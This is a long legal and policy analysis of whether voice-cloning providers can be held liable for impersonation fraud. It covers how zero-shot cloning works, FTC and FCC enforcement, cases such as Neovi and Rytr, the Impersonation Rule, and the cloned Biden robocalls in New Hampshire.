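# Liability of voice-cloning providers when their models are used for impersonation fraud

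## How cloned voices are used in fraud and who is in the chain

Voice cloning uses a recording of a real person to generate new speech that sounds like them. Film studios use it for dubbing, publishers use it for audiobooks, and people losing their voice to illness use it to keep something of how they sound. Fraudsters use it to pose as someone the listener trusts, such as a relative, an executive, or an official.

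The fraudster is liable for the fraud, but that is seldom much help to the person who paid, because the fraudster is hard to identify and often in another country. Attention then moves to the businesses whose products were involved. One of them is the provider, the company or group that builds, hosts or publishes the voice-cloning model. Most of the law that might apply to a provider is older than the technology. How it applies depends on what the software does, who controls it while a fraudster is using it, and whether anyone can show afterwards which software was used.

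### How the software copies a voice

Speech software once needed long studio recordings of a person before it could imitate them. Current systems are "zero-shot", meaning they can imitate a voice that was not in their training data. The developer trains the model once, on a very large amount of speech from many people, and the user then supplies only a short clip of the new voice. Qwen3-TTS, a text-to-speech model from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained on more than 5 million hours of speech, according to the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026).

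An encoder, a neural network trained to tell speakers apart, first reduces that clip to a list of numbers called a speaker embedding. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) gives the length of this list as 192 numbers in ZONOS3-Mini, a model that the San Francisco company Zyphra released in November 2026. The embedding describes how the person sounds and depends little on the words in the clip. The user then types what the voice should say. The model uses the text and the embedding to predict a sequence of audio codes, each standing for a small slice of sound (80 milliseconds in the faster version of Qwen3-TTS), and a decoder turns the codes into a sound file. Because the embedding affects the prediction, changing it makes the same sentence come out in a different person's voice.

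Qwen3-TTS has a second mode, in which the user supplies a recording and its transcript and the model continues in the same voice. Voice conversion is a related technique that takes speech instead of typed text as input. The fraudster talks, and the software makes the speech sound like the person being impersonated. That suits a live conversation, but text-to-speech is now nearly as quick. The smaller Qwen3-TTS model produces its first sound about a tenth of a second after it receives the text.

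Qwen3-TTS can clone a voice from three seconds of audio, and *Zero-Shot Voice Cloning for Synthetic Data Augmentation in Children's ASR* (2026) gives 3 to 10 seconds as the normal range for modern systems. The recording doesn't have to be clean either. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) compares several systems, including commercial ones, on cloning from noisy and echoing speech. A fraudster could therefore clone a voice from a voicemail greeting or a few seconds of a birthday video.

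*Beyond the Benchmark* (Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues, 2026) tested how convincing cloned voices are by playing three listeners pairs of clips from recorded meetings, one real and one cloned, with the same words in both. The listeners mistook the Qwen3-TTS clone for the real recording in 27% of rounds in one mode and 36% in the other, where guessing would give 50%. None of the three other systems tested exceeded 9%. The panel was very small, but the clones were easier to detect than they would be on a phone call, because the listeners could replay both clips and compare the clone with the genuine recording. They recognized the clones by missing background noise, an even speaking rate and, for two of the listeners, flat emotion, which a frightened parent on a poor phone line would struggle to notice.

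### One call, from the recording to the payment

Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number one morning in May 2026. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. He first asked for $20,000, according to WSLS (2026), a Virginia television station. Then she heard what she took to be her daughter, sobbing and apologising briefly before the voice cut off. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports that the man ordered Del Mastro not to speak and to leave the house at once, and kept her on the phone for five hours. During the call, she wired $5,400 to Mexico from several places. He told her she would find her daughter at a grocery store. When nobody was there, she rang her daughter, who had been at work all day. The police are investigating, and Del Mastro does not expect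 to get the money back.

Arshad does not identify the recording the fraudsters copied or the software they used, though she notes that such clips often come from videos on Instagram and TikTok. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1505* says only that AI was "reportedly" used, and Good Morning America called its use suspected. That caution is reasonable, because a human accomplice can also produce a few seconds of crying, and a mother who has just heard that her daughter is in danger will imagine much of the likeness herself.

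If the voice was a clone, the call passed through a chain like this one:

| Party | Part in the fraud | What the party can see at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaker (the daughter) | Her recorded voice is the raw material | Nothing |
| Platform | Carries the public video that holds her voice | The video, but not why somebody copied it |
| Model developer | Trains the cloning model | Depends on whether the developer also runs it |
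| Hosted service | Runs the model for the fraudster | The account, the uploaded clip, the text to be spoken |
| Fraudster | Makes the clone, places the call, collects the money | Everything |
| Phone carrier | Connects the call | Numbers, duration and calling patterns |
| Bank or money-transfer company | Sends the payment | Payer, recipient, amount and destination |
| Defrauded person (the mother) | Hears the voice and pays | A voice and an unfamiliar number |

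The same chain is also used to steal larger sums. Cole (2026) reports in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* that fraudsters cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner in February 2026, and a private bank transferred $108 million as a result. The title refers to a smaller case, in which a local resident received a voicemail in the voice of Steve Moser, a Florida law officer, as part of a wave of calls about fake arrest warrants.

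### Who can stop it while it is happening

The developer and the hosted service may be one company or two, which matters a good deal for liability. A hosted service runs the model on its own servers, so every clone begins with a request to the company. Each time, the company can check whether the speaker agreed, refuse a clip, block a script that reads like a ransom demand, close an account, and keep logs for the police, though it may do none of these things. Of the six services that Consumer Reports assessed in 2025, four checked consent only by having the user tick a box.

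The publisher of an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, can intervene only before release. Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use. Zyphra published the weights of ZONOS3-Mini with the code to run and retrain it, and the model works in real time on a laptop or a phone. Somebody who clones a voice on their own device sends nothing to Zyphra, so the company has no account to close and no log to search. It also cannot recall the copies. If another company runs the same files on its servers and sells access, that company is a hosted service and can intervene, but the original publisher still cannot.

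Fraudsters lose little quality by using open voice-cloning models. Clark and colleagues compared the open model ZONOS3-Mini with closed commercial systems in four languages and found that its clones ranked second in similarity to the speaker on clean recordings and first on everyday ones. The developer made these measurements itself, using software rather than human listeners. Even so, a fraudster turned away by a careful hosted service can use a free model of about the same quality, and a provider in court can be expected to argue this.

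### What the loss figures count

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, is one of two US agencies whose figures most writers quote. It counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level, out of about $16 billion for all fraud. The imposter figure rose by nearly 20% in a year and is based on more than 1 million reports. People who posed as businesses took nearly $1 billion, and people who posed as government agencies took about $920 million. Other imposters, including romance scammers, took the remaining $1.6 billion or so. These totals do not separate scams that used cloned voices from other scams, such as text messages about unpaid road tolls.

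The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects complaints from the public, comes closer. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It recorded 22,364 of them, with $893 million in losses, out of roughly a million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. The FBIWL defines "AI Related" as information that "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so the count includes any complaint that mentions AI, whether or not an investigator has confirmed its use. Most of the AI-related losses had little to do with phone calls that imitate a familiar voice.

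| Crime type | AI-related loss, 2025 | How the FBI describes the use of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment | $632.0 million | Chat software that runs thousands of conversations; fake videos and voices of celebrities and executives |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | Emails in an executive's style; cloned voices that ask for a wire transfer |
| Confidence and romance | $19.0 million | Fake profiles and scripts; cloned voices of relatives in distress |
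| Employment | $12.6 million | Faked voices in online job interviews |

The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. Its rows total 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million, which leaves about $95 million of the headline figure without a category.

People reported losing "over $5 million" in 2025 to distress scams, the FBI's name for calls like the one to Del Mastro. The figure appears in a paragraph about AI, and iTnews, in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, reported it as money lost to cloned voices. The FBI describes it only as reported losses to distress scams, so it may include calls in which human impersonators used no software. Neither agency's figures include an official total for voice-cloning fraud. The $893 million is far too broad, and the $5 million covers only one kind of call.

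Both numbers also leave out everyone who never complained. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults for *United States of Scams* (2026) and found that only 13% of the scams they described had been reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Victims who told anyone mostly told their bank. Of those who reported to nobody, 75% thought a report would not get the money back and 58% were unsure where to send one. Victims report larger losses to the agencies more often, but still only 20% of the time for losses of $2,000 or more.

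Gallup put total losses at about $68 billion for the year, more than four times the FTC's number. The estimate is rough because it rests on roughly 300 respondents who had themselves lost money, and a few very large losses pull up the average (across the scams in the survey, the median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578). The survey's funders also include a bank (JPMorganChase), a carrier (AT&T) and a platform (Meta), each with an interest in who is held responsible for scams. Still, the gap is wide enough that the official counts must be far too low.

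### Why a fraud is hard to trace to a tool

In the same survey, 12% of the scams involved AI or a deepfake, as far as the victims knew. The true share could be higher, because victims may not recognize a good clone, or lower, because they may mistake a human mimic for AI. As an example of an unclear case, Cole cites reports of warrant scams in Georgia and Pennsylvania that mention callers who sound like local officers but don't mention cloning.

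Identifying the product is even harder. The victim heard the voice on the phone and seldom has a recording. Even with a recording, a listener can't tell one company's model from another's, and phone lines strip out much of the detail an analyst would want. The FBI labels complaints that refer to AI, but the label has no field for which AI was used. Fraudsters know which product they used, but the police rarely catch them. A hosted service could sometimes determine from its logs whether its model was used, if someone knew to ask that service before it deleted them. Open-weight models leave no such logs, so a victim could have a strong legal theory against providers in general and still not know which one to sue.

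### The terms of a liability claim

Most claims require **fault**, meaning that the defendant intended harm, ignored a serious risk, or took less care than a reasonable company would have. A few rules impose liability without fault (strict liability), including in some claims about defective products.

**Causation** has two parts. The loss must not have been going to happen without the defendant's conduct, and the two must be connected closely enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. A provider can contest the first part by arguing that the fraudster could have used another tool or an accomplice who could feign distress, and the second by arguing that a stranger's deliberate crime came between the software and the payment.

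A company has **actual knowledge** of a wrong when someone there is aware of it, and **constructive knowledge** when it had reason to know, whether or not anyone did. Every provider knows that some people use voice cloning for fraud, but very few know when a particular customer is doing so. Much of the law depends on whether a claim requires general knowledge that fraud occurs or knowledge of the specific fraud. A hosted service would struggle to deny that it had reason to know if a customer uploaded dozens of unrelated voices and typed pleas for ransom, but the publisher of an open-weight model never receives that kind of information.

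A defendant is directly liable for its own wrong, such as selling a product without a legally required safeguard, and secondarily liable for helping or inducing someone else's wrong. Secondary liability normally requires proof that the other person committed the wrong and that the defendant knew something about it, so it is usually harder to prove than direct liability against a company that never dealt with the victim.

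If the voice in the call to Martinez was a clone, the call had two victims with different claims. The daughter, as the speaker, had her voice copied without permission but lost no money. The mother, as the defrauded person, lost $5,400. Payment law determines whether a bank or transfer company must refund her. The wrong to the daughter was complete once the software produced her voice, which on a hosted service happens on the provider's machines. The mother's loss, which is the one counted in fraud statistics, is further removed from the provider. It came after a phone call, five hours of threats and several wire transfers, none of which the provider could see.

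## The Federal Trade Commission and companies that supply tools for deception

The FTC can challenge a company's general business practices without tracing a particular call, whereas a victim who sues a provider has to connect that provider to her own loss. The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A fraudster who poses as somebody's daughter to get money plainly violates that ban. Whether the company that supplied the voice also breaks the law depends on how far the FTC and the courts will extend rules that long predate the software.

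### Supplying the means to deceive

Under the doctrine of means and instrumentalities, a company can violate the FTC Act by supplying others with the means to deceive consumers. In an early example, *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold underwear labelled as wool when much of it was cotton. The shopkeepers who bought the underwear knew what the labels meant, so the manufacturer had not deceived its own customers. The Supreme Court still upheld the FTC's order against the manufacturer because the labels misled shoppers.

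The FTC treats supplying tools for deception as the supplier's own violation (direct liability, in the terms used above). This matters because the FTC Act has no provision on aiding someone else's violation. The FTC set out the modern version of this theory in the Federal Register (2024). Under it, a company is liable if it passes along a false or misleading claim and knows, or has "reason to expect", that the claim may deceive consumers.

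The FTC's standard example, given in the law firm Wiley's *FTC Targets AI and Potentially More in Impersonation Fraud Rulemaking*, is a person who makes official-looking tax-agent badges for sale. The badge already carries the false statement when it is sold, and hardly anyone needs one for an honest purpose. A voice-cloning model contains no false statement until a user supplies a voice and a script, and many users are honest. To bring a provider within the doctrine, the FTC would have to rely mostly on the words "reason to expect".

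A practice can be unfair even if the company makes no false statement. Under the test Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and if benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it. A small loss to each of many people can count as substantial. The test suits a complaint about carelessness, such as selling a cloning service without checking whether the speaker agreed. A provider would reply that the fraudster caused the injury, that a person who gets an alarming call can hang up and call the relative who supposedly made it, and that film studios and patients benefit from easy access to the tool.

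The Telemarketing Sales Rule, an FTC rule on sales calls, forbids anyone to give "substantial assistance or support" to a seller or telemarketer while knowing, or consciously avoiding knowing, that they are breaking the rule's main provisions. Conscious avoidance means roughly suspecting the truth and choosing not to look, which is harder to prove than having reason to know. USTelecom, a trade association for broadband companies, noted in comments to the FTC that the agency has used this provision against companies that enable robocalls.

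The rule covers only some voice-cloning fraud, because it applies to calls that try to sell goods or services or to raise money for charity. The man who called Deborah Del Mastro wasn't selling anything, so a provider that knowingly helped him would probably fall outside the rule. The rule would fit better if a caller used a celebrity's cloned voice to recommend an investment, or a pastor's to ask for donations. Even then, the FTC would need evidence of what the provider knew about that customer, and the publisher of an open-weight model normally has no customer relationship with the people who use it.

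### What a rule adds

The FTC can sue over deception and unfairness without writing a new rule, but it has trouble recovering money when it does. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the agency had long used to recover money in federal court allowed only injunctions, which are orders to do or stop doing something.

The FTC can still seek refunds in two ways. If the company has broken an FTC rule, the agency can go directly to a federal district court. If no rule covers the company's conduct, FTC staff must first argue the case before the agency's administrative law judge and obtain a final decision from the Commission, which the company can appeal to a federal court. The FTC must then file a new case in a district court and prove that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

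The FTC can also seek civil penalties for a first violation of a rule, up to $53,088 per violation in 2025. It must show that the company knew, or that the circumstances fairly implied it knew, that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that a rule prohibited it. Companies that break only Section 5 generally pay no civil penalty the first time.

The FTC made only modest claims about how much fraud this would prevent. In its March 2024 Federal Register notice, it cited research suggesting that the size of a penalty deters people less than the chance of being caught. For fraudsters abroad, that chance is small. Several commenters who supported supplier liability argued that foreign fraudsters are beyond the reach of US courts but buy services from US companies that the courts can reach. They mentioned payment processors and internet companies. A hosted voice-cloning service in California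 is in much the same position.

### The company that printed other people's cheques

*FTC v. Neovi* is the most useful precedent for holding a voice-cloning service liable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided it in 2010. Neovi ran a website called Qchex. A customer entered a name, a bank account number, a payee and an amount, and Qchex created a cheque and sent it by email or post. Qchex did not reliably check that the customer had the right to use the account, so a fraudster who had seen someone's cheque could copy the account number and have Qchex draw new cheques on that account.

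Between 2000 and 2006, Qchex froze more than 13,000 accounts for fraud, but those accounts had already produced about 155,000 cheques worth more than $400 million. The company tried several fixes, none of which stopped the fraud.

The Ninth Circuit held that Qchex had caused harm by its own conduct, creating and delivering cheques that it had not verified, and that the fraud was a predictable result. It rejected Neovi's argument that the company's dishonest customers had caused the harm. The FTC did not need to prove that Neovi intended the fraud or knew that a particular cheque was false, since the company had reason to believe that customers were drawing large numbers of cheques on accounts that weren't theirs. The court also found that the other two parts of the unfairness test were met. Most account holders had never dealt with Qchex and could not have protected themselves, and those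 who got their money back still spent time and effort on it. The convenience of the service did not outweigh the damage.

The facts look similar when the customer supplies a voice instead of an account number. A customer gives the company something that identifies another person, the company doesn't ask whether that person agreed, and it produces an item that strangers will trust. But how well the comparison holds depends a good deal on the kind of provider.

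| | Qchex | Hosted cloning service | Open-weight publisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the false item is made | The company's system | The company's servers | The user's own device |
| Who delivers it to the victim | The company | The fraudster | The fraudster |
| Whose permission the company could check | The account holder's | The speaker's | Nobody's, once the files are public |
| Signs of fraud that reach the company | Complaints and thousands of frozen accounts | Clips, scripts and account activity, but few complaints about a specific call | Almost none |

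The hosted service closely resembles Qchex because it makes the voice itself and could ask for proof of consent first. Qchex also sent the cheques it created, but a court could treat that difference as minor because the Ninth Circuit objected to creating unverified cheques as well as to sending them. A provider would certainly contest this.

The FTC would find it harder to show that a cloning service had fair warning of the fraud. Banks and account holders had the forged cheques and could complain to Qchex, which is partly why the company froze so many accounts. A cloned voice on a phone call leaves nothing comparable, so a hosted service may be used for a good deal of fraud but receive few complaints. The FTC could instead use the service's own logs as evidence that it had warning.

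The analogy mostly fails for open-weight models because the publisher does not create any particular voice and has no continuing practice to correct. The FTC would have to argue that releasing the files without built-in safeguards was itself the unfair practice, which goes well beyond what the Ninth Circuit decided.

The FTC would also find it harder to recover money today. The trial court in *Neovi* ordered the defendants to give up about $535,000 in revenue, but since the *AMG* decision the FTC can no longer obtain that kind of payment through the injunction provision.

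### The Impersonation Rule and the clause on suppliers

The FTC began work on an impersonation rule in December 2021. The draft it published in October 2022 banned posing as a government or a business and providing the means and instrumentalities for doing so. The ban on suppliers included no express requirement that they know about the impersonation. Twenty-two comments addressed this ban. Most supported the idea but asked for changes, often because the commenters feared that a company could be liable for a fraud it knew nothing about.

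Commenters disagreed about how much a supplier should have to know to be liable. The American Bar Association's intellectual property section proposed the standard "knew or should have known". The Consumer Technology Association wanted liability only for companies that knew or consciously avoided knowing. NCTA, which represents cable companies, wanted to require both actual knowledge and a product that was itself deceptive, and an industry group that works on messaging abuse wanted to require proof of wilfulness or bad faith. The American Bankers Association, whose members face demands to refund fraud losses, was content with the clause as drafted. A few commenters asked the FTC to name particular violations in the text, including deepfake technology.

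The FTC left suppliers out of the final version of its *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, which took effect on 1 April 2024. The rule prohibits impersonation of governments, businesses, and their officials or agents. It would cover the voicemail in the voice of Florida law officer Steve Moser and the call in the voice of a law firm's managing partner. It doesn't cover a caller who pretends to be somebody's daughter, although that is still deception under Section 5.

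On the day it published the final rule, the FTC proposed to fill both gaps. Section 461.4 would ban the impersonation of individuals, real or fictitious. Consumers had reported about 153,000 cases of family and friend impersonation from 2019 to 2023, with losses of roughly $339 million. Section 461.5 would ban supplying a product or service if the supplier knew, or had "reason to know", that someone would use it for impersonation that breaks the rule. The FTC approved the final rule and the proposal 3-0. Its announcement mentioned voice cloning and identified AI platforms as possible targets.

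"Reason to know" is the constructive knowledge standard, and the proposed wording left open whether general awareness that some users commit fraud is enough. If it is, § 461.5 comes close to strict liability for the whole industry. If the provider must have reason to know about a particular customer, the clause covers a hosted service that ignores warning signs but not most open-weight publishers. The FTC asked the public whether the phrase was ambiguous.

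Consumer groups wanted the clause. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and several other organizations argued that suppliers often act as gatekeepers, so making them liable would discourage them from supporting scams. This argument is stronger for a company that can refuse a customer than for one that has already given its product away.

The FTC's December notice in the Federal Register (2024) lists several objections to the clause from technology groups. The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, said that none of the reports in the record identified a supplier passing on a false statement. Three trade associations asked whether companies would have to police misuse of their products and how much that would cost, and warned that the clause could discourage new tools. TechFreedom, a think tank, questioned the constructive knowledge standard and asked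 how the clause would apply to AI tools covered by Section 230, the law that protects online services from some claims over what their users post.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, disputed the FTC's statement that the proposal would not change what is legal. The objection had some merit, because the cases on means and instrumentalities mostly concern suppliers who pass on something false, such as a misleading label, whereas § 461.5 covered any goods or services. The FTC had some support in an older, broader statement of the doctrine, under which anyone who hands another person "a means of consummating a fraud" is also guilty. But the FTC treated it as settled that this rule applies to a general-purpose tool with many honest users, which no court had established.

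In December 2024 the FTC decided not to proceed with § 461.5, the supplier clause, "at this time", giving no reason beyond "further consideration". Commenters had asked for a hearing on disputed facts, and at least one had asked for cross-examination, but every fact they disputed concerned that clause. Once the FTC set it aside, the ban on impersonating individuals, which even Andreessen Horowitz supported, could go to a short hearing without fact-finding or cross-examination.

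The hearing took place on 17 January 2025, and Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, took part, according to its *FTC Impersonation Scams Rule Comments*. The ban had evidently not taken effect by September 2026. The amendment would have added "Individuals" to the rule's title, but the FTC still called it the Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses that month. The rule therefore still imposes no civil penalty on a fraudster who clones a relative's voice or on the company that supplied the clone.

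### Rytr and the return of the general-purpose tool

While the supplier clause was still pending, the FTC tested a similar theory against Rytr, which sold an AI writing assistant with more than 40 uses, from emails to advertisements. One use was generating customer reviews and testimonials. In September 2024, according to Inside Privacy, the FTC accused Rytr of unfairness and of providing the means and instrumentalities for deception, as part of a group of cases it called Operation AI Comply.

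The FTC alleged that Rytr's review feature produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. It concluded that the feature had "no or de minimis legitimate use". Rytr settled, and the December 2024 order banned it from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials. Because of the settlement, no court had to decide whether Rytr broke the law, so the case didn't test the FTC's legal theory.

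Two Republican commissioners dissented. Andrew Ferguson objected to condemning a tool "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud", as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*. Melissa Holyoak argued that unfairness requires proof of harm, and that the FTC should not ban a useful feature because some people could misuse it.

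A year later Ferguson was chairman and the FTC had only two members, both Republicans. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the FTC voted 2-0 to cancel the Rytr order, with the company's consent. The *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* begins with President Trump's executive order on American leadership in AI and discusses Rytr only later. Hogan Lovells reports that the FTC had reopened an order on its own initiative only a few times in 25 years, nearly always to modify it.

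The commissioners also gave legal reasons, which matter more for voice cloning because they could outlast the policy. On means and instrumentalities, they found that the FTC had not alleged that Rytr made deceptive statements itself, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that Rytr knew or had reason to know that customers were using it to deceive. They warned that if the possibility of misuse were enough, the law would condemn the makers of pencils, paper and computers. On unfairness, they found no evidence that the feature had injured consumers or was likely to.

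"Reason to know" is still on that list. The current Commission rejected the claim that Rytr's product was unlawful because people could misuse it, but it did not reject constructive knowledge as a basis for liability. A voice-cloning service that kept serving an account after repeated fraud reports would be in a worse position than Rytr. It is less clear whether reason to know would be enough by itself for a tool with many honest uses, or how specific the warning would have to be.

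Rytr also differs from a cloning service because a tool that drafts reviews has nobody obvious to ask for permission, while a cloning service copies an identifiable person and can ask them. The argument about pencils does not account for this difference. The FTC could therefore object to a service's failure to check for consent rather than to cloning itself, much as it objected in *Neovi* to unverified cheques rather than to online cheque-writing. That would meet part of Ferguson's objection, since an order could require consent verification, whereas the Rytr order banned the feature outright.

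The Commission might still refuse to bring such a case. The AI Action Plan also covers investigations that began under the Biden administration. Reed Smith notes that, under the plan, the agency must ensure these investigations don't advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation. A new case against a provider would meet the same objection inside the agency. In its announcement about Rytr, the FTC promised to pursue those who "use AI to violate the law" and those who deceive consumers about what their AI can do, but it did not mention companies whose customers break the law.

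### The 2026 notice on advertising

On 24 September 2026 the FTC (2026) asked for comments on whether to update the Impersonation Rule, this time out of concern about advertising platforms. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the FTC's notice as naming "search engine, social media, and other digital marketplace platforms" that profit from optimizing ads for third parties, legitimate or not. Ad optimization means using data about people to decide who sees an ad. If a scam ad attracts clicks, the system can show it to more people who are likely to click.

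Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the FTC's criticism that platforms "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". That criticism could also apply to a hosted service that charges a fraudster a monthly fee. But the notice is about selling and targeting advertisements, and nothing in the FTC's description of it extends to companies because they build, host or publish voice models. The notice would cover a company that both sells advertisements and provides voice models, such as Google or Meta, as an advertising platform. A fraudster who clones a voice and phones the victim directly may never use an ad.

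It is also an early step, as the FTC has published no draft text. *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule* (2026) notes that the agency may take some other action instead of changing the rule. In comments dated 30 November 2026, EPIC asked for duties to verify who is buying ad optimization, to refuse confirmed impersonators, and to keep certain records. A supplier clause might have encouraged hosted cloning services to take similar steps, but EPIC proposed these duties for advertising systems.

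The notice does show that the present Commission is willing to consider holding companies other than the fraudster responsible. An ad platform is an easier target for the FTC than a company that sells a tool and has no say in whom the customer calls, because the platform itself chooses who sees each scam ad and earns money from showing it.

### Whether careless cloning is already illegal

Consumer Reports, which tested six cloning services in 2025, argues that companies with weak safeguards may already be breaking consumer protection law, and it has petitioned the FTC to act. On this view, the FTC can bring a case without first reviving § 461.5, because Section 5 applies to voice-cloning companies as it does to any other business.

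Unfairness is the more promising basis, and the FTC would model its case on *Neovi*. It would define the practice narrowly, as offering to clone any voice with no check beyond a ticked box. The injury would be the money lost to fraud, and perhaps also the harm to speakers. Speakers can't reasonably avoid that harm, because most people have a few seconds of their voice online and never learn that somebody has copied it. Defrauded people could in theory hang up and verify the caller's story, but callers like the one in Martinez work hard to prevent that. On the benefits, the FTC would argue that nearly every honest user could still clone a voice with consent, so the cost of a check should be weighed against the fraud it would prevent.

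Causation is the weakest part of the case. Under the Rytr decision, the FTC would need evidence of injury from the product in question, which national loss figures can't provide. Unlike a private victim, the FTC can demand companies' internal records before suing anyone, and Hogan Lovells notes that the agency is already using that power to study the advertising, safety and data practices of several AI companies. Logs from a hosted service could show how many accounts were closed for fraud and how quickly, which is the kind of evidence that lost Qchex its case. If the logs showed little fraud, the case would be hard to bring, and that would probably be the right result.

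The FTC has a simpler case against a provider that makes promises about safety. If a company tells the public that it prevents cloning without consent but accepts a ticked box as proof of consent, its claim may be deceptive. The FTC would not need to argue means and instrumentalities, and the Rytr decision would not be an obstacle. However, the remedy could be small, because the company might only have to stop making the claim.

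The present Commission's view does not bind the courts or a later Commission, and *Neovi* is still good law in California, where many AI companies have their offices. State attorneys general can also sue under state laws on unfair and deceptive practices, many of which resemble Section 5. Hogan Lovells suggests state enforcement may become more common, particularly if state regulators want to respond to the change in federal priorities.

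## The Federal Communications Commission and AI-voiced phone calls

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the phone network, applies the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) to synthetic voices on calls. The TCPA sets fixed damages for each illegal call and, unlike the Telemarketing Sales Rule, doesn't require the caller to be selling anything. But a voice-cloning provider is liable under it only if a court treats the provider as having made the call, and that is hard to establish against a company that only generates audio.

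### Consent and damages

The Act forbids using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" to deliver a message to a home phone line without the recipient's prior express consent, unless an exemption applies. A parallel provision covers mobile phones, emergency lines and hospital rooms (US Code, GovInfo). Telemarketers need written consent. The recipient of an illegal call can sue for $500 per violation regardless of what the caller knew, or for actual monetary loss if that is more. The court can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly.

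In February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that these restrictions cover "current AI technologies that generate human voices", as quoted in Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024). The ruling covers both wholly synthetic voices and voices cloned from a clip of a real person, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). The Act still applies when a live person is on the line. The FCC had already applied it to "soundboard" calls, in which an agent chooses recorded phrases to play.

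If the sobbing that Deborah Del Mastro heard was a clone, her call was much like a soundboard call, since a man did the talking and her daughter's cloned voice came in briefly. A fraudster who speaks through voice-conversion software is a harder case, because a person says every word even though the listener hears a synthetic voice.

*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a client alert from Wiley, points out that robocalls with AI-generated voices are still legal if the caller follows the same rules as for any other recorded message. A clinic can use a cloned voice for appointment reminders, for example, if its patients have agreed to such calls. The headline on the FCC's (2024) news release, which announced that the agency had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal, is therefore an overstatement. Somebody in Del Mastro's position could sue under the Act for the $5,400, possibly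 tripled, but the obvious defendant is the caller, whom she can't find.

### The cloned Biden calls in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, 9,581 calls played a message in a cloned voice of then-President Joe Biden. It told likely Democratic voters to "save your vote for the November election". The caller was trying to deceive voters and asked nobody for money, so the case can't show how a court would divide a fraud loss. It is still the best example of enforcement, because investigators identified almost everyone involved.

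The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) describes how the calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. He emailed it at 8:57 on the Saturday morning to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew AI tools. The magician, who received $150, had sent back two versions by 10:13, reportedly made with ElevenLabs software.

Kramer gave the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. He also supplied the list and told the company to make the calls appear to come from a number associated with a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who knew nothing about it. Voice Broadcasting placed the calls using the equipment of Life Corporation, which has the same owners, and the carrier Lingo Telecom put some of them onto the public phone network.

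| Party | Part in the calls | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steve Kramer | Commissioned the clone and the calls | $6 million FCC penalty; acquittal in the state criminal trial; default judgment in the private suit |
| The magician | Made the recording | No penalty in the FCC's order; gave a declaration in the private suit |
| ElevenLabs | Reportedly supplied the cloning software | No penalty in the FCC's order; not a defendant in the private suit |
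| Voice Broadcasting and Life | Placed the calls | Settled the private suit and agreed to screen future campaigns |
| Lingo Telecom | Carried calls onto the network | $1 million settlement with the FCC; settled the private suit |

The FCC's order mentions ElevenLabs only as the tool used to generate the audio. To identify it, the agency relied on an NBC News report and an analysis of the audio by Pindrop, a voice-security company. The calls, by contrast, could be traced from company to company, because each one in the call path could identify the customer that had sent it the traffic.

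### Where the penalties fell

The FCC imposed Kramer's $6 million penalty under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans displaying misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm. It did not base the penalty on the TCPA or on its AI ruling, which it issued after the calls. The FCC started from $1,000 per call, doubled it because the conduct was deliberate and egregious, and multiplied by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. A human mimic reading the same script from the same false number would have broken the same law, but the FCC did treat the cloned voice as evidence of intent and as one reason for a larger penalty.

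Lingo's violation also concerned caller ID. US carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to vouch for the numbers callers display, and Lingo had given the false number the highest level of assurance, which made other carriers less likely to catch it. The FCC (2024) proposed a $2 million fine, and Lingo settled for $1 million and promised to check its customers more carefully.

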